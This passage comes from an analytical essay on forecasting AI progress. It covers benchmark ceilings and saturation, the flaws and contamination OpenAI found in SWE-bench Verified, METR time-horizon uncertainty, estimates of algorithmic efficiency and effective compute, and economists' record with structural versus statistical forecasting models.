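A trend in scores can continue only while the benchmark still has problems that separate better models from worse ones. When those run out, scores level off even if the models keep improving, so a forecaster has to work out how much of the flattening comes from the benchmark.

### What a sigmoid repairs

In February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A straight line through those two scores reaches 105% after another two years. A sigmoid avoids this by drawing the straight line through the log-odds of the score $s$ instead:

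$$\ell = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The log-odds are 0 at a score of 50% and 2.9 at 95%. For the two SWE-bench scores they are 1.09 and 1.44, a difference of 0.35. Adding 0.35 every six months gives 2.84 after two years, or a score of 94.5%.

The sigmoid keeps the forecast below 100%, but it can't restore information that the scores have lost. If the $n$ questions are a random sample of the questions someone could have asked, the standard error of the log-odds is

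$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,s(1-s)}}$$

On 500 questions, the standard error of the score's log-odds is about 0.09 at a score of 50% and 0.21 at 95%. The score is more precise at 95%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point instead of 2.2, but each percentage point there corresponds to a much larger difference in ability. With the invented steepness of 0.1 per index point used earlier, the standard error of the estimated ability rises from 0.9 index points at 50% to 2.1 at 95% and 4.5 at 99%. If ability grows by 14 index points a year, 4.5 points is about four months of progress.

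### When the true ceiling is below 100%

Adding questions reduces random error, but it doesn't help if some of the answers in the key are wrong. Suppose mislabelled questions limit even a perfect model to 92%. With $c$ for the true ceiling, the correct formula is

$$\ell = \ln\frac{s}{c-s}$$

A score of 88% then means log-odds of 3.1, whereas the ordinary formula gives 2.0. At the same invented steepness, the forecaster underestimates the model by 11 index points, or about nine months of progress. The forecaster would report the ordinary standard error, which is 0.14 at 88%, but the 1.1 error in log-odds is eight times as large.

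A wrong ceiling also distorts the trend, because the error in the log-odds grows as scores rise. At a score of 50%, the error is only 0.17. But if the best score goes from 50% to 88%, the log-odds seem to rise by 2.0 when they really rise by 2.9. The trend then misses almost a third of the progress, and progress seems to be slowing down.

Forecasters can add the ceiling to the formula as another unknown. Krajewski and colleagues assume in their main analysis that a perfect model would score 100%, but they also propose a version of their law with a lower ceiling. Fitting the ceiling is difficult because scores far below it hardly depend on it, while estimates of ability from scores near it depend on it heavily. A score of 88% converts to log-odds of 3.8 if the ceiling is 90% and 2.5 if it is 95%. Checking a sample of questions by hand is a better way to find the ceiling than fitting a curve.

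A plateau in scores doesn't prove that a benchmark has reached its ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest score observed in practice. If they are indistinguishable at a lower score, it calls this stagnation. Human-level performance isn't the ceiling, since a benchmark can still distinguish between models that all score above people.

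### Time horizons at the end of the task suite

A time horizon has no maximum, but METR can measure it well only if the model fails enough of the tasks in METR's suite. METR (2026) gave a wide interval for Claude Opus 4.5 and stressed that time horizons aren't precise. Cotra gives the time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6, and the news site Tokenfeed reports the one for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

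| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom. That is 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the doubling time METR estimated in November. The whole interval for Mythos Preview lies inside the one for Opus 4.6. METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random set of tasks from the suite and estimating the horizon again. Comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the overlap suggests, because a draw with unusually hard tasks lowers the horizons of all the models together.

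The intervals are wide mainly because the suite has so few long tasks. Opus 4.6 reliably solved four of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. If a hypothetical model succeeded on 60% of 19 tasks of exactly eight hours, and its log-odds of success fell by 0.6 each time the task length doubled, its horizon would be 12.8 hours. But with only 19 tasks, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 38% to 82%, which corresponds to horizons from 4.5 to 46 hours. The real calculation also uses hundreds of shorter tasks, but when a model nearly always solves those, they provide little evidence about the task length at which its success rate falls to half.

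The human times for long tasks are also more likely to be guesses. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%, which is small compared with the effect of having few long tasks. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, had a larger effect on the estimates themselves, raising the horizons by 28% to 47%.

A different statistical model can recover some precision. METR originally estimated a separate slope for each AI model, which is difficult when a model fails on very few tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that using one slope for all AI models predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. Using a shared slope assumes that the success rates of strong and weak models fall equally fast as tasks get longer.

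The longer tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues let METR measure models that were too capable for the old suite to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The update also uses METR's capability index, the MCI, which gives forecasters a second series to compare with the time horizons.

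METR can't keep lengthening the tasks without a lot of work. A commenter on the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that several researcher-years went into an incomplete set of human timings for two earlier collections of tasks. The commenter expects building and timing tasks to get exponentially harder while the results become less meaningful, partly because most jobs longer than 16 hours aren't self-contained.

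Cotra suggests that the concept of a time horizon may break down when tasks take several weeks. A month-long project splits fairly naturally into smaller jobs, whereas a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among colleagues. If agents could divide any project this way, a model that reliably did 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any length, and its horizon would suddenly become much longer than expected from the trend. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a task would take a large team instead of one person, which would require estimating how well people can share the work on each task.

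### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. For its 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems, of those 500, that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

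In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct program that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The remaining seven had other faults.

Some of the 82 problems must be solvable, perhaps because a model guesses what the tests require or has seen the answer. If all 82 were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%, and the sigmoid forecast of 87% for January 2026, described earlier, would have been out of reach. But by September 2026, ten models had passed 90% in Vals AI's minimal program.

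OpenAI found evidence that models had seen answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, the model's written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the problem didn't specify, along with the correct version of the software that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem description for at least some problems.

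Faulty tests lower the ceiling, while contamination lets models score above it, so the same score can imply very different abilities. A score of 80.9% has log-odds of 1.4 if the ceiling is 100% and 3.4 if it is 83.6%. If the model solved 31 of the faulty problems from memory, it solved about 89% of the 418 sound ones, which gives log-odds of 2.1. A forecaster can't choose between these figures without knowing which problems the model solved and how.

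OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. It now prefers SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination when it questioned models.

### Ways to keep measuring progress

The simplest remedy is to write harder tasks. A forecaster who joins the new scores to the old trend has to assume that both sets of tasks measure the same ability, and needs some models tested on both. Old models can't always be tested on the new tasks. METR left more than half of its models out of the January 2026 revision, partly because some were no longer public and others would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets them use tools.

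A capability index combines several benchmarks, so the others can still measure a model that has reached the ceiling on one. This assumes that progress on different benchmarks reflects the same general ability. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a general index of 166, a maths index of 170 and a software index of 164. Claude Fable 5.1 has a lower general index, 164, but a higher software index, 167. If software benchmarks saturated first, leaving only maths benchmarks, the index would overstate GPT-6 Astra's lead across both fields. Old and new benchmarks also need to overlap in difficulty. If every model scores either near 100% on the old benchmark or near 0% on the new one, the data can't determine how much harder the new one is.

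Continuous scores can keep improving after a model has solved the problem. In METR's experiment on AI help with research, for example, a working training script that runs in five minutes is better than one that takes ten. To extend a trend in such a score, a forecaster has to decide which improvements count as equal. Halving the running time from ten minutes to five might be much easier than halving it from two minutes to one. The hardware also eventually prevents further gains.

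Evaluators can also hold the result constant and measure how much time or money it takes to reach. METR's figure for how much faster people worked with Claude Fable 5 is one example. A speed-up isn't capped at 100%, but the comparison assumes that the results are equally good, which is easy to check for a script and harder for less clearly defined work. Tokenfeed reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found that AI models completed a year's worth of manual penetration testing (attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses) in three weeks. That would be about 17 times as fast, if the models' testing was as thorough as people's. Evaluators who measure cost also have to separate improvements in the model from changes in the developer's prices.

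### Whether loss avoids the ceiling

Loss can keep falling after benchmark scores have levelled off, so a structural compute chain can still distinguish between models that score about the same. But the chain's final step, from loss to score, needs the same ceiling as a direct fit. If the true maximum is 92% and the sigmoid rises to 100%, even a perfect loss forecast gives the wrong score. Loss also has a floor, $E$, which the forecaster has to estimate to extrapolate the power law. Like a score's ceiling, the floor matters more as models approach it.

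Recent OpenAI data show how much the link between loss and capability can change. The company published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

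Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's sped up when loss began to fall faster, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Suppose an index rose by 14 points a year throughout. A chain fitted to the earlier period would equate each 0.022 drop in loss with 14 points, so it would predict a gain of 99 points a year from the faster drop.

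METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning, and that OpenAI's models have relied on this, rather than on lower loss, to varying degrees over time. Both indices let models produce more output to reach an answer, so scores can rise without much change in loss. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Techkoll reports that Kaplan also said reinforcement learning greatly raised capability on measures including Epoch AI's index, with almost no change in loss. A forecaster who uses loss to get around a benchmark's ceiling therefore also has to model post-training.

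### Choosing benchmarks that still have room

Dropping saturated benchmarks can create a false slowdown. Suppose five skills improve by 20 index points a year and another five by 8, so the average is 14. The benchmarks for the faster skills tend to saturate first. If the forecaster removes them and averages the rest, growth appears to fall from 14 points a year to 8, although every skill is improving as fast as before.

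The choice of replacement benchmarks can instead make the trend steeper. Naam notes that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. Reinforcement learning also works best on these tasks, so replacements drawn from them may show faster progress than a broader set would.

Designers can also exaggerate progress by keeping only the questions that the current best model fails. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. It gets about 500 wrong, and these become the new benchmark, on which its recorded score is 0%. A later model of the same ability would score about 50%. Running the old model again on those questions would reveal the mistake.

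Forecasters can limit these biases by choosing which skills to track before looking at the scores. They can also keep a saturated benchmark in the data as a lower bound on ability, as in the estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview.

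## Estimates of effective compute

Forecasters who work from compute use effective compute to allow for better algorithms. It is the product of two quantities:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = G \times C$$

$C$ is physical training compute and $G$ is algorithmic efficiency, which equals 1 in the reference year. If current methods need only a third of the compute to match the reference year's loss, $G$ is 3, and a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP counts as $3 \times 10^{25}$ effective FLOP. A developer can count $C$, but researchers have to infer $G$ by comparing models from different years.

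### Comparing old and new models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with losses on standard test texts. They then took the usual scaling law for parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$, and let each parameter and token count for more every year:

$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{g_N t})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{g_D t})^{\beta}}$$

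Here $t$ is the number of years since the reference year. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so efficiency grows at the rate $g_N + g_D$, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every $\ln 2/(g_N+g_D)$ years. The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grows by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

At a rate like this, efficiency would have grown about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

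Ho, Denain and colleagues, who built the capability scale described earlier, used that scale instead of loss. They assume that a model's capability is

$$\theta = k \ln C + q$$

where $q$ is the quality of its algorithms and data. They first estimated $k$ by comparing models within three Llama families. With $k$ fixed, they could calculate $q$ for every model and see how fast it rose at the frontier. On average $k$ was 0.168 and $q$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

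The estimate depends heavily on which model family $k$ comes from. Llama 1 gives 5× a year, Llama 2 gives 4× and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. In Llama 3.1 capability rose less with compute, so the calculation attributes more of the progress since then to better methods. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1× to 50× a year.

A simpler approach is to pick a capability level and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, does this for models from 2023 to 2025 and finds that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This measures how little compute later models need to match an existing level, which may be easier than reaching a new one. The estimate also relies on few models, which can make it unreliable. For example, a line through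 just Grok 4 and GPT-5, which matched Grok 4 a month later with a fifth of the compute, implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of $5^{12}$, or 244 million, each year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reviews these and other estimates and gives a best guess of 10× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. That guess predates most of the speed-up METR found at Anthropic, so the current rate at the frontier may be higher.

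### Gains that depend on scale

These estimates treat $G$ as a number that rises with time and is the same for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training LSTMs and Transformers on the same text. The LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads text one token at a time. Today's language models are built on the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017.

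The part of the loss above its floor fell as $C^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs and $C^{-0.093}$ for Transformers. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with compute $C$:

$$G(C) \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx C^{0.39}$$

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9 times at one level of loss and 29 times at a lower loss. Removing the main improvements made to Transformers since 2017 hardly changed the exponent.

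Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which is typical of notable models in 2023. They estimated a total gain since 2012 of a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 per year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain comes from two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch to Transformers, and the discovery in 2022 that developers should train models on more text for their size. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain could be as small as a factor of 20.

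If this is right, much of what researchers have recorded as algorithmic progress was an effect of growing compute. The Transformer's advantage could keep rising after 2017 without new inventions, as long as developers kept building larger models. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline architecture. Recent Transformers that activate only part of the network for each token gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers is constant at about 2 times.

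The extrapolation is long, since the largest experimental models had 29 million parameters and the runs used less than $10^{18}$ FLOP. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The result also conflicts with the earlier fit to published models, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the Transformer's advantage at 6.6 times (interval 3.2 to 28) for $10^{22}$ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues get 352 times at nearly the same scale.

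A later experimental post, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, reports a gain of about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. At the high end, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates 3.5 times a year from how time horizons rise with compute within model families.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (1.5× to 64× with updated data) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
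| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× | Benchmark capability, mostly pretraining compute |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 2× to 40× | Time horizons |
| MIRI | 20× | 2× to 200× | Catching up with an existing level |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | All training, including post-training |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 1.8× to 2.6× | Experiments extrapolated to 2023 scale |
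| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6× | not given | Fixed data and model size |

The ranges aren't all the same kind of interval. The range for the extrapolated experiments shows only the effect of changing the exponent gap by 25%, spread over eleven years, so being narrow doesn't make it the most reliable.

### Inputs that outsiders can't see

All the estimates based on released models rely on training compute, which developers have not disclosed for most leading models. Even a developer's total computing capacity is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind's capacity in December 2025 at the equivalent of 1.0 to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

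Even an exact total would not be enough to determine the size of a training run. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers and the rest for research and development. An unknown part of the rest went to experiments, which in 2024 took more compute than the final training runs. Experiments help researchers find better algorithms, so a developer that doubles its computing capacity may increase $C$ and, after a delay, $G$.

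Reinforcement learning is another gap in these estimates. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Too few figures are public to estimate how post-training compute has grown. If one model used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and its predecessor used none, an estimate based on pretraining compute alone would overstate the efficiency gain between them by a factor of 2.

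Reasoning models raise the same problem at inference, when a model is answering. On some benchmarks, early reasoning models improved as much as they would have with ten times more pretraining compute, but they also use far more compute on each answer. Counting only training compute therefore treats the whole gain as an algorithmic improvement.

$G$ also includes data quality. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by the researcher Beren Millidge, argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better training data. Millidge bases this mostly on experience and doesn't give detailed evidence. Better data would help explain how efficiency could have grown 10 times a year. Epoch AI finds that rate puzzling because it implies about a millionfold improvement in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two models' designs don't differ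 enough to make that plausible.

Some of the better training data comes from other models. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. That looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency if a researcher counts only the compute used to train the smaller model. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, but developers don't always disclose distillation.

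### Why the total is easier to estimate than its parts

Suppose a forecaster knows that effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year. Algorithms then contribute a factor of 3 if physical compute grows 4-fold a year, or 2.4 if it grows 5-fold. Both growth rates for physical compute are realistic. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 5-fold a year for frontier language models since 2020, while Gundlach and colleagues use 4.1-fold for a broader set of notable models.

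| Effective compute after two more years | Compute 4×, algorithms 3× | Compute 5×, algorithms 2.4× |
|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 144× | 144× |
| Compute growth falls to 2× a year | 36× | 23× |
| Compute stops growing | 9× | 5.8× |

These two estimates agree as long as both trends continue, as do the date and compute forecasts in the backtests. If 12-fold annual growth in effective compute corresponds to 14 points a year on a capability index, the index would still rise 6.2 points a year in the first case and 4.9 in the second after compute stopped growing.

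Software's percentage share of progress also depends on the assumed growth rate of compute. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli estimates that software progress multiplies effective compute by 6.3 a year and makes up 55% of total progress, which implies that compute grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year. If compute grew by a factor of only 3 a year, the same software progress would be 63% of the total.

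The difficulty remains even if every compute figure is exact, because compute and release date still rise together. Suppose the date and the logarithm of compute, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, correlate at $\rho$. In a regression of capability on both, the standard error of each separate effect, relative to the standard error of their sum, is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}$$

This is 3.2 at a correlation of 0.95 and 7.1 at 0.99. If the fit overestimates the contribution of compute, it underestimates that of time, so their sum hardly changes.

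The capability scale shows the same pattern in real data. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They estimate that it would rise by about 0.1 to 0.5 units a year if compute were held fixed. A forecast for a year with fixed compute could therefore range from almost no progress to almost the normal rate.

Converting capability into effective compute adds another uncertainty, because the result depends on $k$. A capability gain of 0.55 units equals a 16-fold increase in effective compute if $k$ is 0.20, as in Llama 2, and a 98-fold increase if $k$ is 0.12, as in Llama 3.1. Forecasters know the total gain in capability well, but an estimate that effective compute grows 12-fold a year already assumes a value for $k$.

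Offsetting errors also appear within the algorithmic part. In the 2024 fit to loss, better algorithms shrink the model-size term by 0.4% a year and the data term by 3.6%, but both intervals include zero. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled data, a high value for one usually came with a low value for the other, and the sum was positive in 95% of the fits. They can therefore show that efficiency improved, but not whether the gain came from better use of parameters or of data. Forecasts simulated from this formula would greatly overstate the uncertainty in the total if they drew the two coefficients independently rather than jointly.

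More data would shrink these errors, but it wouldn't remove a bias that Whitfill (2025) describes in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Developers test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much to spend on a large run. If developers with unusually good methods can lead the field without much training data, better methods will be correlated with smaller datasets. A fit across developers will then underestimate how much data contributes and attribute too much progress to the passage of time. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the bias is reversed.

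Whitfill simulated this using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. With true data efficiency rising by 45% a year, the fit gave 93% when method quality and dataset size had a correlation of −0.5, and 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5. There is some evidence of overestimation. Controlled experiments put the exponent on data at about 0.37, but the 2024 study got 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so it could be too high by a factor of nine. With the 2024 coefficients, correcting for this would lower the estimated growth in data efficiency from 2.5 times a year to 1.1 times. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and the two exponents could differ for other reasons, including the range of model sizes in the data.

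Researchers can avoid the bias by setting the compute for training runs themselves. They can also look for something that changed developers' compute without affecting their algorithms, as a delayed chip delivery might.

### The charge of circularity

Economists estimate productivity growth as the Solow residual, the growth in output that labour and capital don't account for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress the same way, as the growth in capability that compute doesn't account for. Critics can fairly object that a quantity calculated from capability scores can't then explain those scores.

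Suppose an AI model's score corresponds to 120 units of effective compute and its training run used 40 units of physical compute. Dividing the first by the second gives an efficiency of 3. If the run actually used 60 units, the efficiency becomes 2, and the product is still 120. The calculation reproduces every score whatever the compute figures are, so a perfect fit to past scores is no evidence for the compute model. Extending a series of effective compute derived from scores in this way is the same as extending the scores in different units.

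The best reply is that controlled training runs measure parts of $G$ without using the scores of released models. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9 times over LSTMs at small scale. Adding published estimates for better datasets and other changes they didn't test raises the gain to about 76 times. Their extrapolated total of 3,360 accounts for about four-fifths of the earlier 22,000 on a logarithmic scale, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. This supports the view that the residual reflects real improvements in training. But most of the agreement comes from the extrapolation, and the experiments don't cover reinforcement learning or anything developed since 2023.

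A forecaster can also test the residual by estimating the growth rate of $G$ from older models only, then using $G \times C$ to predict the scores of newer models whose compute is known independently.

### When multiplying is wrong

The product $G \times C$ assumes that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. If the saving grows with scale, a forecaster can still write $G(C) \times C$, but can't hold $C$ fixed and assume $G$ will keep rising at its historical rate, because part of that rise came from growth in $C$.

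*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme alternative in which capability, measured in units of effective compute, is

$$\min(G, C) \times C$$

If $G$ is 100 and $C$ is 10, the result is 100. Making the algorithms ten times better doesn't change the result, because there isn't enough compute to use the improvement. Raising compute tenfold increases the result a hundredfold, to 10,000. A forecaster who multiplied $G$ by $C$ here would badly overestimate what better algorithms could do for a developer with limited compute.

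The historical pattern may not hold if compute stops growing. Developers were planning larger runs, which may be why they looked for and found so many methods that work best at large scale. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that help at their current scale.

Multiplying the gains from separate innovations can also overstate the total. When Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements one at a time, the product of the gains was 21.7, but the improvements combined gave a gain of only 7.9 because some of them overlapped.

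Distillation can also make the formula overstate effective compute. Suppose the best existing model used $10^{25}$ FLOP and a developer distils it into one that needs only $10^{24}$. The formula gives a tenfold gain in efficiency and implies that a new run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would perform like one of $10^{26}$. But the small model learned by imitating the large one, and the new run would have no stronger model to imitate.

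Finally, $G$ can differ between developers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a leading company may keep its algorithms and data secret, so that its gains don't spread to other companies. Multiplying each company's compute by an industry-wide efficiency estimate would then understate the leader's effective compute and overstate that of companies without its methods.

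## The forecasting record of structural and statistical models in economics

Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether to forecast a series by modelling its causes or by extrapolating from its past values. They have much longer records than AI forecasters and have often tested both approaches on the same data.

### Two kinds of economic model

A structural model starts from assumptions about how people behave. In a widely used example that Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published in 2007, households decide how much to work and spend, firms can change their prices only now and then, and a central bank sets the interest rate. Economists call this type of model a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. They estimate 36 parameters of the Smets–Wouters model from seven quarterly data series.

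A reduced-form model leaves out behaviour and fits patterns in the data. An autoregression predicts a series from its own past values, and a vector autoregression (VAR) predicts several series from the past values of all of them:

$$y_t = a + A_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + A_p y_{t-p} + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ lists the values in quarter $t$, the matrices $A_1$ to $A_p$ hold the weights on the previous $p$ quarters, and $e_t$ is the unpredictable part. With seven series and two past quarters, the model has 105 coefficients, so it can easily fit noise. A Bayesian VAR limits this by starting from a simple assumption, such as that each series will stay where it is, and departing from it only as far as the data justify.

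Structural and statistical models overlap. Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013), in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, note that under a technical condition a DSGE model is a VAR whose coefficients must satisfy certain restrictions. A forecaster who builds a one-step compute fit from the scaling law for loss likewise uses theory to restrict the fit.

### The Lucas critique

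Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that economists could not use relations fitted to past data to predict the effects of a new policy. The argument has four steps:

1. The coefficients in an economic model summarise people's decisions, such as how much to save or what price to charge.
2. Those decisions depend on what people expect, and their expectations depend on how the government conducts policy.
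3. When the government adopts a new policy rule, people therefore decide differently, and the coefficients change.
4. A relation estimated under the old rule can't be relied on to hold under the new one.

Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. For years inflation varies unpredictably around 2%, and everyone expects 2%. An economist who fits a line to these years finds that unemployment equals 6% minus half of inflation. If the government then holds inflation at 6%, the line predicts unemployment of 3%. That prediction may be right for a while, but once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%.

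Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) reports that Lucas acknowledged his point was not entirely original. Keynesian economists doubted that it explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. The argument shows that a relation can shift when policy changes, but not by how much. It also gives no reason to distrust a fitted relation while policy stays the same.

One response was to repair existing models. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* uses two models of the US economy to simulate constant growth in the money supply, but assumes that people form their expectations rationally under each policy. Others doubted that such repairs were enough. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* cites a demonstration that Lucas's own strategy for evaluating policy is open to the same critique,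 and proposes modelling the choice of policy too. Governments choose policies in response to circumstances, so people may anticipate a new rule.

### Sims's objection

Christopher Sims criticized structural models in *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980). To separate causes, these models assume that certain variables have no direct effect on others. Sims called many of these assumptions "incredible" because modellers adopted them to make estimation possible, without good reason to believe them.

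For example, a modeller can't work out how coffee buyers respond to price from prices and quantities alone, because supply and demand both shift. The modeller might assume that frost affects only supply, and use frosts to estimate demand. But buyers who hear a frost forecast may stock up before prices rise, so frost affects demand too. When expectations matter, almost anything that helps people predict the future can affect almost any decision.

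Sims proposed vector autoregressions (VARs), which let every variable depend on past values of every other. But economists have to add some restrictions back before they can use a VAR to separate the effect of a policy from the effects of everything else that changed with it.

### The record since 1972

Structural models did poorly in early comparisons with statistical models. In 1972 Charles Nelson compared the forecasts of the large FRB-MIT-Penn model of the US economy with those of simple equations that predicted each series from its own past values. The simple equations were as accurate or more accurate.

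Smets and Wouters revived interest in structural forecasting by showing that their model could compete with VARs. In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (2010), Edge and Gürkaynak tested their model on US data from 1992 to 2006. They re-estimated it at each of 104 forecast dates, using only the data available at the time, and compared its forecasts with those of a Bayesian VAR and the Federal Reserve staff's judgmental forecasts. The structural model had the lowest typical error for growth and inflation, except for inflation at very short horizons.

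However, all three methods forecast growth and inflation very poorly. Edge and Gürkaynak measured this by regressing the actual values on the forecasts. The table gives the share of the variation in the actual values that each set of four-quarter-ahead forecasts accounted for.

| | Structural model | Bayesian VAR | Fed staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Output growth | 8% | 1% | 0% |
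| Level of the interest rate | 48% | 60% | 72% |
| Change in the interest rate | 17% | 16% | 3% |

The level of the interest rate looks easy to forecast mainly because it moves slowly. The structural model's inflation forecasts six quarters ahead had a typical error of about 0.9 percentage points a year, which gives a 95% interval 3.6 points wide. A constant forecast equal to the actual average over the period did about as well as any of the three methods, and often better, but nobody could have known that average in advance.

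Edge and Gürkaynak attribute the poor forecasts more to the calm of the period than to the models. Inflation varied almost randomly around a steady average, so there was little to predict. An earlier study had rated the Fed staff's inflation forecasts as excellent, but it covered years when inflation swung widely. An effective central bank can also make inflation unpredictable, because it counteracts any rise it foresees. Even a correct model will forecast badly in such a period, so Edge and Gürkaynak argue that a model with a poor record may still give reasonable answers to what-if questions. The poor record is no evidence that it does, since a wrong model would also forecast badly.

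Gürkaynak and colleagues then compared the same structural model with a wider set of reduced-form models on data from 1992 to 2007. This table gives the structural model's error in percentage points (per quarter for growth and inflation). The other rows give each reduced-form model's error divided by the structural model's, so a number below 1 means the reduced-form model was more accurate.

| | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
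|---|---|---|---|
| **Output growth:** structural model's error | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Autoregression | 0.94 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
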